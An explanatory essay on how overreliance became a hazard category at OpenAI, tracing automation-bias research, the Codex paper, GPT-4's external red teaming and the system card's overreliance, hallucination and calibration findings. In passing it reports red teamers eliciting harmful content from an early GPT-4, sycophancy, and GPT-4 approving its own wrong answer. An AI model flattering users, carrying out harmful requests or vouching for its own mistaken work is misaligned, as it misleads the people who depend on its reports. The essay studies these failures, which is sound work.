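# Overreliance as a Hazard Category at OpenAI, from GPT-4 Red Teaming to the Model Spec

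## What does overreliance mean, and who had described it before GPT-4?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting or depending on a system's output when the output is wrong or when the situation calls for checking it. OpenAI treated overreliance as a separate hazard in March 2023, when it released the language model GPT-4 and gave overreliance a section of the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its risks, tests and safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI had also arranged for people outside the company to look for the model's flaws and harms, a practice called external red teaming. By then, engineers and psychologists had studied overreliance on aircraft and hospital systems for more than 25 years, and OpenAI's own researchers had written about it in 2021.

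The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a system's output when it is right. A user who avoids both has calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. The same person might reasonably take a model's word on the capital of Peru and check every citation it offers in a legal argument. Researchers also use "calibration" to describe how closely the confidence a model states or assigns matches how often it is right. Users can still trust a well-calibrated model too much or too little, for instance if they skip over the confidence figures.

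Overreliance is also distinct from hallucination. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, whereas overreliance is something a person does with the output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six nonexistent cases that a language model had supplied. If the lawyers had looked up the cases and removed them, the model would still have hallucinated, but the lawyers would not have overrelied on it. Fabrications are harder to catch because models phrase them as fluently, and often as confidently, as anything else. But people can overrely on output that contains no hallucination, such as working code with a security hole. Overreliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues use the term, also includes giving a system a task that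 it should not have been given.

### Counting accepted errors

The simplest way to measure reliance is a two-by-two table of whether the model is right and whether the user accepts its answer. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of a user's 100 questions correctly, and the user accepts 77 of the right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
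| Model is right | 77 | 3 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 18 (overreliance) | 2 | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 18/20, or 90 percent. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 3/80, or just under 4 percent. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), uses the same grid and calls the two good outcomes "correct AI reliance" and "correct self-reliance".

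The low underreliance rate mostly reflects a habit of saying yes. This user accepts 96 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones, so hardly tells them apart. The overall acceptance rate, 95 in 100 here, is no better a guide to judgment. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why with an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override exactly its mistakes, their joint accuracy is 100 percent. If they override only correct advice, it is 33.3 percent.

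Now let the model in the invented case improve. It answers 95 of the 100 questions correctly, and the user, who has stopped looking for mistakes, accepts all 5 wrong answers. The overreliance rate has risen from 90 to 100 percent. The number of errors the user accepts has fallen from 18 to 5. Both follow from one product:

accepted errors = number of answers × model's error rate × overreliance rate

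Before the improvement, this gives 100 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 18 accepted errors, and afterwards 100 × 0.05 × 1.00 = 5. So "more overreliance" can mean that users catch a smaller share of the errors or that more errors get past them, and a better model can increase the first kind while reducing the second. If the improvement leads the user to ask 400 questions instead of 100, the accepted errors come to 20, slightly more than at the start. The formula also gives a wrong film date the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

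The plain table also cannot separate following the model from agreeing with it. Suppose the user already believed 10 of the 18 wrong answers they accepted. The model did not change the user's mind in those cases. The user accepted 8 of the other 10 wrong answers, so the rate is 80 percent. To make this correction, experimenters have to collect the user's own answer before showing the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases in which the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter and counts overreliance only when the user starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human's, so reliance is undefined when the two are the same.

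These choices make published figures hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases in which they had begun with the right answer. That rate can't be compared directly with the 90 percent above, because its denominator includes cases in which the advice was right. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the figure rose above 10 percent. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found the measures still fragmented. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, so even a settled measure would for now describe mostly people without expertise.

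Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. Passi and colleagues use Fok and Weld's distinction between judging the outcome and judging the strategy. If a person is right 60 percent of the time on a task and an AI is right 99.999 percent of the time, an unsure person who follows the AI has made a sensible choice, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Under the two-by-two table, that occasion still counts as overreliance, while a hurried nurse who accepts a dosage without reading it does not count if the dosage happens to be correct. The definition at the head of this section covers the nurse, since the situation called for a check, but a researcher who wants to count such cases has to observe the checking as well as the answers. The table also has no cell for a language model's answer that is right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth.

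### What research on automation had found

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, and defined misuse as overreliance. Misuse in this sense leads to biased decisions and to failures of monitoring, as when an operator stops watching the instruments. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 flights, a detector that catches every fault but sounds wrongly on 1 percent of flights will produce about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and crews will learn to ignore it.

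The remaining term, abuse, concerns designers and managers. It means automating a function without due regard for how that affects the people who must work with it. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. On their account, an operator who trusts a machine too much may be responding to a badly designed job, and telling the operator to be careful would not fix the design.

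Psychologists working on aviation named one of the mechanisms automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. That definition distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it.

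Both kinds appeared in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect support raised errors by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people working without it. This comparison is good evidence that participants could find the errors but did so less often once a machine seemed to be doing the job. *Black Box Warning* cites a study with a similar result from ordinary clinical work, in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

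According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people using an imperfect decision aid are least likely to catch its errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. The user in the invented example who stops checking a model that is right 95 percent of the time is therefore behaving much as clinicians do.

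The most influential account of trust in this literature is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which drew together work from psychology, sociology and engineering. It opens by describing an accident in which pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The paper contrasts these accidents with the case of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits.

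Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behavior. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may use a tool they distrust because the deadline is in an hour. A survey asking whether people trust a chatbot therefore cannot establish whether they overrely on it, and Raees and Papangelis found that recent experiments support this point.

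Lee and See also define calibrated trust precisely. On a graph with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical, good calibration is the diagonal, overtrust lies above it and distrust lies below. They add two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability, so a person who trusts an excellent system barely more than a poor one has low resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or component of a system. Users need highly specific trust when a language model writes good summaries but bad citations, so that they rely on the former more than the latter.

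### Over-reliance in OpenAI's Codex paper

OpenAI took up the term in July 2021, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen and colleagues. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. The first heading in its section on hazards was "Over-reliance", which Chen and colleagues called one of the key risks of using such models in practice. Codex could suggest code that looked correct but did not do what the user wanted, and they expected novice programmers to be particularly at risk. They also noted that the suggestions could be insecure. They concluded that safe use required human oversight and vigilance.

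The passage drew on tests of the model. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase or deleting every third character, and found that each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, three extra steps would make success roughly 8 to 27 times less likely. In another example, Codex was told to add 3 to one number, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. It produced tidy code that left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. When a prompt already contained subtle bugs, the model tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even when told to write correct code, and this gap grew with the size of the model. A programmer who had overlooked a bug was therefore likely to get worse suggestions, with no obvious sign of the change.

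This evidence shows that Codex made mistakes that are easy to miss, but the over-reliance passage gives no figure for how often programmers missed them. Chen and colleagues wrote that reminding users of a model's limits in the documentation was conceptually straightforward, but acknowledged that only empirical work could show how to keep people vigilant across levels of experience, interface designs and tasks. Elsewhere in the hazard section, they listed interface design, mandatory code review and output filtering among the measures that might help. They also warned that as capabilities improve, "it may become increasingly difficult to guard against 'automation bias.'" They gave no data for this prediction, though it fits what the medical literature had found about reliable machines.

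The hazard section borrowed its method from safety engineering, where analysts look for conditions that could lead to harm before it occurs. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the framework OpenAI had built for models like Codex. The framework linked the search for hazards to tests of how well a model understands and carries out increasingly complex and abstract instructions, compared with humans.

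Microsoft, whose Azure cloud OpenAI had used to train Codex, had its own researchers studying overreliance. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2022) reviewed about 60 papers from several fields on how overreliance happens, how to measure it, its consequences and how to reduce it. It defines overreliance more narrowly than we do here, as users starting to accept incorrect outputs. Passi and Vorvoreanu pointed out that the resulting errors can eventually make people lose trust in AI systems, so overreliance may turn into underreliance. Their larger concern was that policymakers and practitioners were calling for more human oversight of AI, which makes users the last line of defense against its failures. They argued that overreliance makes users less able to notice those failures.

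## What did the GPT-4 red teamers see, and did it create the category?

In August 2022, two months after Passi and Vorvoreanu published their review, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, which had finished training that month. When OpenAI released the model the following March, it listed twelve risks that it had explored, the last of which was overreliance. The public evidence suggests that the testers contributed to this category but did not create it. Testers who later described their work had seen GPT-4 invent facts and approve its own mistakes, but they did not report seeing ordinary users accept those mistakes. OpenAI had also written about over-reliance before it began using external red teams.

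### How OpenAI ran the exercise

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 experts took part in the red teaming. OpenAI mainly looked for expertise in fairness, alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), industry trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education or healthcare. The list of fields does not show that anyone studied how people respond to the model, though a specialist in human-computer interaction could well have done so.

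OpenAI started with a hypothesis about which areas carried the most risk, had the experts test those areas, adjusted its plan and repeated the process as it added safeguards. The experts worked with early versions of the model, including GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safety mitigations. They also used versions whose safeguards were still in development. Smith (2023) interviewed one of the experts, Paul Röttger, whose company made a tool for detecting toxic content, in *'The risk surface is massive'*. Röttger would ask for something like an Al Qaeda recruitment message and report the result to OpenAI. After OpenAI worked on the problem, he would retry the prompt and get a refusal.

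The experts put in very different amounts of time. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report based on interviews with more than a dozen testers, wrote that they spent 10 to 40 hours each and that OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour. Lauren Kahn, who studies how AI affects the risk of unintended conflict, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, 2023). Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark, got access as a customer and then joined the red team. He wrote that he worked on it 80 hours a week for two months (*Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, November 2023).

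Labenz thought the project was poor. He counted only about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and wrote that OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. His count may cover only the months he was there, and he had reason to resent OpenAI, which removed him from the red team after he discussed the model with a member of its board. But many of the testers who spoke to Murgia called the assessment rigorous. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* drew on interviews with four people who had tested OpenAI's models, most of whom thought the company took safety seriously. One GPT-4 tester described the staff running the process as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work."

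OpenAI said it had picked red teamers for their research or experience in the chosen risk areas, which favored people with higher degrees or industry careers, and that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It acknowledged that this probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model, and that its way of finding testers favored risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Overreliance was such a risk. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI had already written about it, so a group recruited this way might well have raised it regardless of how GPT-4 behaved. The group also included few novices, the users whom Chen and colleagues had expected to be most at risk from Codex.

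### Confident mistakes

Labenz gave the most detailed account of the model's errors in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast recorded two weeks after the launch. He said that language models make things up, and that this becomes harder to notice in a field you don't know as the models become more capable. So he replayed with the model consultations he had already had with a doctor, an immigration lawyer, a garage and a dentist, because he knew how they had turned out.

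In the dental case, Labenz described a blob of white material that a previous dentist had left on the back of a tooth. The model mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light, which he then remembered happening, and it recommended nearly the same treatment he had eventually received. Most of these tests went just as well. But he had deliberately chosen cases he could check, and he said that finding them was the hardest part. His successes are therefore little evidence of how he or anyone else would have handled a wrong answer in an unfamiliar field.

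The model did worse in a more elaborate experiment. Labenz set up a program in which GPT-4 could break a goal into parts, write and run code, search the web and delegate tasks to fresh copies of itself. Shortly after Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022, he asked it whether she was alive. The model often fetched a page with the answer and then wrote code that searched the headline for an exact phrase such as "Queen Elizabeth dies". If the headline used other words, the code returned "no", and the model concluded that she was still alive.

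Labenz had included a final step in which the model reviewed the question, the code and the result. It approved the wrong answer on the grounds that the code looked reasonable and the answer addressed the question. A person who saw only this step would have received a false answer marked as approved, which matters to anyone hoping to use the model to check its own work. Labenz then added a warning to the prompt that the model tended to be overconfident about how websites were structured. Such warnings helped somewhat, but he never really solved the problem.

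OpenAI listed a tendency to "double-down on incorrect information" as one of GPT-4's faults in the card's section on overreliance. The Queen Elizabeth case comes close, but there an early error survived a later check, and nobody had told the model it was wrong. When asked about weaknesses, Labenz brought up a transcript in which Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot built on GPT-4, insisted to a user that it was still the previous year. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would not say he had seen that kind of behavior in testing, though the model was bad at taking in the current date when he supplied it. OpenAI may have had other examples of doubling down, but it did not get this one from Labenz.

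Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi. She told Murgia that it hallucinated more in Farsi, with a higher proportion of made-up names, numbers and events. A bilingual user's trust would need what Lee and See call specificity, so that it could differ between the two languages. Pakzad's comparison doesn't show how far Farsi speakers believe the model's errors.

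Other prominent testers looked for different things. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers and found a place to make the compound. He worried that people would use correct answers to do dangerous chemistry. Röttger concentrated on harmful content. Aviv Ovadya, in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, discussed fraud, manipulation and the model's effects on public institutions and trust, but not users who accept a wrong answer. Murgia listed Anna Mills, a writing teacher, as testing for learning loss, but quoted no finding from her. Learning loss is close to OpenAI's concern that dependence could erode skills.

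### Who gives way to whom

The testers' accounts contain two kinds of deference. A model defers to its user when it drops a correct answer because the user objects, or repeats an opinion because the user holds it. Researchers use "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A user defers to the model by accepting its answer over their own judgment, which is overreliance if the answer is wrong.

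Sycophancy and overreliance can reinforce each other. Someone who asks a leading question may get agreement and become more confident in a mistake. But reducing one won't necessarily reduce the other. A less sycophantic model is more likely to stick to its answers, which may persuade more people when it is wrong. OpenAI treated the two separately in the system card, which mentions sycophancy only in a footnote about the model's biases and worldviews. The footnote cites earlier research for the observation that sycophancy can worsen with scale, and attributes no findings to the red team.

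Testers saw mixed signs of sycophancy. During the project, Labenz listed "gullibility" among the model's important weaknesses. He also found that GPT-4-early would carry out almost any request, however harmful, though obeying an instruction is different from agreeing with a false statement. Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language, told Murgia that he had tried hard to get the model to persuade him to undergo conversion therapy. It kept resisting, even when he posed as someone religious or from the American South. The two men may have used different versions of the model.

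The best example in these accounts of a user deferring to the model is Labenz himself. Within hours of getting access, he wrote that he was going to it instead of search. In a customer interview with OpenAI, he blurted out that he preferred it to a human doctor. A year later, he wrote that he didn't recommend this in general but that it was still true for him. These statements show a great deal of trust and some reliance. To show overreliance, he would have to have accepted bad advice or skipped a check that the situation called for, and he reports neither. He had also told OpenAI that people working at the edge of human knowledge would often find the model "a total bullshitter".

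Labenz wrote that his fellow testers repeatedly underestimated GPT-4, mostly because their prompts prevented it from reasoning step by step. If he was right, some of them trusted the model too little rather than too much.

### Why finding errors does not measure overreliance

If a tester asks for a legal precedent and finds that the case doesn't exist, the tester has shown that the model can be confidently wrong. That puts the answer in the bottom row of the previous section's two-by-two table. The column depends on what a user does next. The tester's reaction is a poor guide to that, because the tester is an expert looking for faults.

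A red team can show what a model's errors look like, but it measures none of the three factors that multiply to give accepted errors. Suppose a red team collects 200 false citations. If users check and reject 10 percent of such citations, 180 get through. If they reject 90 percent, 20 do. The red team's records would be the same in both cases. They also don't give the model's ordinary error rate, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI warned that the examples in its system card were cherry-picked to illustrate particular harms.

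Researchers have to watch people use a model to measure how often they rely on it too much. They can also test whether a warning or a more hesitant answer makes a difference by randomly assigning some participants to see one. In the card's overreliance section, OpenAI cited "some of our early studies" to support the idea that cautious wording might increase users' trust. A study of users would be the right kind of evidence for that, but OpenAI did not describe the participants, tasks or results, or say whether the red team was involved.

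Even a good list of a model's faults may not change how people use it. Sara Kingsley, a labor economist on the red team, suggested to Murgia that developers should advertise risks clearly, "like a nutrition label". Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined the related idea of teaching users the patterns in a model's failures. Earlier attempts had not fully succeeded, possibly because there were no clear patterns to teach. They sorted the questions in two datasets by label and did find patterns, in the form of sizable groups of questions on which the model often failed. In their user study, teaching improved one metric, which suggests that people can learn where a model is weak, but it did not make people and the model more accurate as a team.

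Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist crime, argued more broadly for studying systems after release. She told Murgia that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". This is especially true of reliance, which may build up over weeks of good answers. The first testers had little chance to observe it. Labenz, for example, worked in OpenAI's developer playground, without a chat interface, before the public had ChatGPT.

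In a later OpenAI white paper, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list four goals for external red teaming: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge and getting an independent assessment. They recommend starting each area of testing from a question about what the risk is, whom it affects and who or what poses it. They also note that testing through the consumer product most closely resembles how people will use a system.

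The limitations they list include cost, psychological harm to testers, and findings that go out of date as the model changes. They also expect that, as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is. Red teamers would then have much the same overreliance problem as users, because an expert who can't see what is wrong with an answer will pass it.

The limitations listed in the white paper do not mention that red teamers are unlike ordinary users. But Ahmad and colleagues call external red teaming one tool among several, and name research on the impacts of AI systems as another. They also cite a 2024 paper on "human interaction evaluations" that Ahmad co-wrote with Ibrahim and others.

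An appendix to the white paper has a table of sample questions for red teams. In medicine and law, testers should ask whether a model has become more or less over-confident and whether it hallucinates more, particularly citations. In the natural sciences, they should ask where its limitations might pose risks "if relied on in high-stakes contexts". Testers can answer the questions about confidence and citations by examining outputs, but for the last question they have to judge what could happen if people relied on the model, without measuring whether people do. Overreliance has no entry of its own in the table. Because the questions are only examples and appeared 20 months after GPT-4's release, they are not evidence of what OpenAI asked the GPT-4 testers.

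### The case for and against a red-team origin

The order of events is strong evidence that red teaming did not create the category. Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's external red teaming of major models to DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, and describe the earlier risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex as groundwork for that red teaming. The Codex paper had already warned about over-reliance in July 2021.

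That paper is also connected to the GPT-4 card. OpenAI chose the areas for expert testing partly based on risks already observed in language models, and cited two works in support, including Khlaaf and colleagues' hazard framework for code-writing models. Khlaaf later commented on drafts of the card. Pamela Mishkin co-authored the Codex paper, the framework and, in 2024, the white paper on red teaming. These connections don't prove who proposed a section on overreliance, but OpenAI did not need testers to learn of the hazard.

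OpenAI also did not credit a tester when it wrote about overreliance in the GPT-4 system card. Elsewhere in the card, it was often specific about outside help. It named the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as the group that ran a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. It said it had recruited forecasters to assess the risk that the launch would speed up competition between AI developers, and it reported their predictions. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants like Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, and that OpenAI then built further evaluations of that ability. OpenAI has published no comparable account of a tester's finding about overreliance leading to an evaluation.

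Some evidence does support a larger role for the testers. OpenAI wrote that they "identified initial risks that motivated safety research", but didn't specify which risks. In a later passage on preparing the model for release, it reported that evaluations with experts had helped show which safeguards worked best. It said it had used these observations, among other things, to improve the user's experience in ways that would reduce the risk of overreliance. This is the most direct link between the red team and the hazard, but it concerns OpenAI's response to overreliance and includes no example of an observation or a resulting change.

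The testers' silence is also weak evidence. The card thanks 41 of them by name, and only some have spoken publicly. Sherwood News found that OpenAI usually asks red teamers to sign nondisclosure agreements covering certain details of the vulnerabilities they observe. One of the specialists in education or human-computer interaction could have sent OpenAI a detailed warning about overreliance that nobody outside the company has read. But OpenAI had already been using the term for more than a year. The red team most likely contributed new examples of convincing errors, which gave OpenAI more reason to worry about a hazard it already recognized.

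## What did the GPT-4 system card say about overreliance?

Section 2.13 of the GPT-4 system card discusses overreliance in six paragraphs. It describes how users come to trust the model too much, predicts that the problem will probably grow as models improve, and lists what OpenAI and other developers could do. Most of the reasoning is plausible, and some of it agrees with older research on automation. But OpenAI published no figures on how users behaved, and two of its remedies, hedging (wording that signals doubt or limits) and stricter refusals, have gaps that it only partly acknowledged.

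### The definition and the three routes

OpenAI began the section by noting that GPT-4 still made up facts, held to incorrect information and got tasks wrong, often more convincingly than earlier GPT models. It attributed their persuasiveness to features such as an authoritative tone and the accurate detail that can surround a mistake. For example, a reader who recognizes nine correct dates in a biography has some reason to believe the tenth, even if it is wrong. Passi and colleagues later described people's related habit of treating an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy.

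OpenAI wrote that overreliance occurs "when users excessively trust and depend on the model", which can lead to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight. This definition combines trust and reliance, which Lee and See had kept separate, and does not say how much is excessive. It treats mistakes as only a possible result, so someone could overrely on GPT-4 for months without accepting a wrong answer. Passi and Vorvoreanu had instead based their definition on users accepting incorrect outputs, which a researcher can count. OpenAI's definition covers more cases, such as a nurse who accepts a correct dosage without reading it, but is harder to turn into a test.

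The GPT-4 system card lists three ways overreliance can happen. Users may stop looking for errors because they trust the model, they may fail to provide the oversight that a particular use needs, or they may use the model in fields where they lack the expertise to spot a mistake. A reminder to check for errors might help with the first problem, but it would do little for someone who can't read a contract well enough to see what is missing. Oversight can also fail when staff are alert, if the organization has no rule about who reviews the model's work before it goes out.

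OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the card, is more specific about oversight. It suggests human review, giving the model additional context, or avoiding high-stakes uses, depending on the application. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited using its models to give legal or health advice, although the company trained GPT-4 to answer medical and legal questions in an approved style.

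The list omits one route to overreliance, which is the effort of checking. Passi and colleagues point out that generative systems produce a lot of material quickly, and that the work of verifying it can discourage people from trying. A programmer who could find a bug in 2,000 lines of generated code, and who doesn't especially trust the model, may still decide that reading all of it would take too long.

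OpenAI also warned that dependency could keep users from developing new skills or make them lose important ones. This can happen even when the model is right. A student who submits a correct proof from GPT-4 every week may learn little mathematics. Losing a skill could also make users more likely to accept the model's errors, because they become less able to check work that depends on that skill. OpenAI worded the warning as a possibility and cited no evidence for it.

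The card describes another danger of dependence in its section on how GPT-4 interacts with other systems. OpenAI wrote that if several banks used the model to think about risks in the economy, they might unintentionally correlate their decisions and create a systemic risk. Each bank's reliance might look sensible by itself. The section on overreliance considers only the individual user, so it does not cover this kind of harm.

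### Why better models might make it worse

OpenAI said overreliance would probably grow as models became more capable and reached more people. It argued that ordinary users would question or check the model's answers less often as errors became harder to spot and general trust in the model grew.

Wider reach increases the number of answers in the formula for accepted errors. Greater capability should lower the error rate, but OpenAI said it also raises the share of errors that users accept. OpenAI didn't specify whether it expected the total number of accepted errors to rise or only that share.

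In section 2.2 of the card, OpenAI wrote that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users build trust when the model gives them true information in areas they know something about. They then carry that trust into areas where they can't check its answers. Labenz tested the model in a similar way, by replaying consultations whose outcomes he knew.

How bad this is depends on how well accuracy in familiar areas predicts accuracy elsewhere. If a model is right 95 percent of the time about a user's own profession but only 70 percent of the time about foreign tax law, experience with the first can lead the user to trust it too much on the second. Roya Pakzad found more invented content in Farsi than in English, which suggests that GPT-4 did have gaps of this sort. OpenAI gave no data on whether users noticed such gaps or carried their trust from one area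 to another.

The other half of the argument is that errors become harder to detect. For example, OpenAI's technical report includes a multiple-choice question about an American rock singer named Elvis who is the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer is Elvis Perkins. To notice the error, a reader would have to know that Presley's father was not an actor, or look it up.

OpenAI's method for reducing hallucinations may have left behind errors that users don't notice. To make GPT-4 more factual, OpenAI trained it on data that included ChatGPT answers users had flagged as not factual, along with additional comparisons from human labelers. Users can flag only the errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and training on flagged answers removes 40 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Users who miss every subtle error would then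 miss 40 errors instead of 50, but the overreliance rate, measured as the share of errors they miss, would rise from 50 to 80 percent even though they trust the model no more than before.

The only work OpenAI cited in section 2.13 was a 2022 review by Passi and Vorvoreanu (reference 96), which it used to support its claim about users ceasing to challenge or verify the model's responses. The review came out before GPT-4 finished training, so it can't show how GPT-4's users behaved. It is a reasonable source for the general point that people accept wrong outputs from AI systems and find those systems hard to oversee. Medical research on decision aids also supports the link between a system's reliability and its users' inattention. OpenAI was forecasting that these findings would extend to a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

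### What the hallucination scores measure

The card does have numbers on hallucination, which OpenAI divided into two types. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the model is told to use only the information in a given text but adds something that isn't there, such as an invented detail in the summary of an article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to a particular text. On internal evaluations, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

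For the open-domain test, OpenAI started from real answers that someone had flagged as false, reviewed them and wrote a factual version where it could. For the closed-domain test, it used human evaluators and GPT-4 itself as graders. The technical report has what appears to be the same 19-point gain, broken down into nine topics, including history, code and business. OpenAI designed those questions to be difficult for the model, so the scores don't estimate how often it was wrong in everyday use.

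These gains matter for overreliance because a model that makes fewer errors gives users fewer to accept. The card doesn't state the scores behind the 19 points, so suppose the error rate on some set of questions fell from 40 to 21 percent. If users had accepted half of the old model's wrong answers, they accepted errors on 20 percent of the questions. They would have to accept about 95 percent of the new model's wrong answers to do as badly. Users' trust would therefore have to grow a great deal to cancel an improvement of that size, unless people also began asking the model many more questions, or more important ones.

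The scores measure the model and not its users, so they can't show whether that happened. The credits in the technical report suggest that OpenAI did some work on the question. They name Pamela Mishkin as lead for economic impact and overreliance evaluations, and list Mishkin, Miles Brundage and Michael Lampe under "Overreliance analysis". OpenAI printed no results under either label. Two and a half years later, Ibrahim and colleagues were still arguing that researchers needed to measure overreliance systematically.

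A weakness of the closed-domain training was that it relied on GPT-4 to find its own hallucinations. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. When it found no more hallucinations, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a pair for training. But GPT-4 could have missed some errors, as it did in Labenz's tests when it approved a wrong answer about whether the Queen was alive. Human evaluation of the results offers some protection against errors that both GPT-4 and the automatic evaluation would miss, but OpenAI didn't report the human and automatic scores separately.

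### Calibration before and after post-training

Users could rely on a model's confidence to spot doubtful answers, but only if that confidence matches how often the model is right. In the technical report, OpenAI tested this on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. It recorded the probability GPT-4 assigned to each answer option (A, B, C and D), grouped the probabilities into bins, and compared the probabilities in each bin with the share of those options that were correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the options to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct.

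The two charts report the result as ECE, or expected calibration error, which is normally the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The pre-trained model, which had only learned to predict text, had an error of 0.007, or an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. After OpenAI adjusted the model toward answers that human labelers preferred, the error was 0.074, roughly ten times as large. OpenAI wrote that this post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

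Averaging over all four options can hide a larger gap on the one the model picks. For example, a model might always give its top option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, while the top option is right 85 percent of the time and the remaining correct answers are spread evenly among the others. The gap is then 12 points on the top option and 4 points on each of the others, for an average of 6, but a user who sees only the chosen answer faces the 12-point gap. This hypothetical model is overconfident, but the error value alone can't show whether GPT-4 was, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap.

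OpenAI also found that the two versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. So post-training seems to have left the model's knowledge of such material about the same while making its confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right. The report doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that training rewards the answers labelers like best, which does little to keep the model's probabilities accurate.

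Post-training also made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The pre-trained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came afterwards. OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60 percent, compared with 30 percent for an earlier version. The released model was therefore more truthful on misleading questions but less well calibrated on exam questions. If section 2.2 is right that truthfulness builds trust, users would have more reason to trust the model but would be less able to judge from its confidence when they shouldn't.

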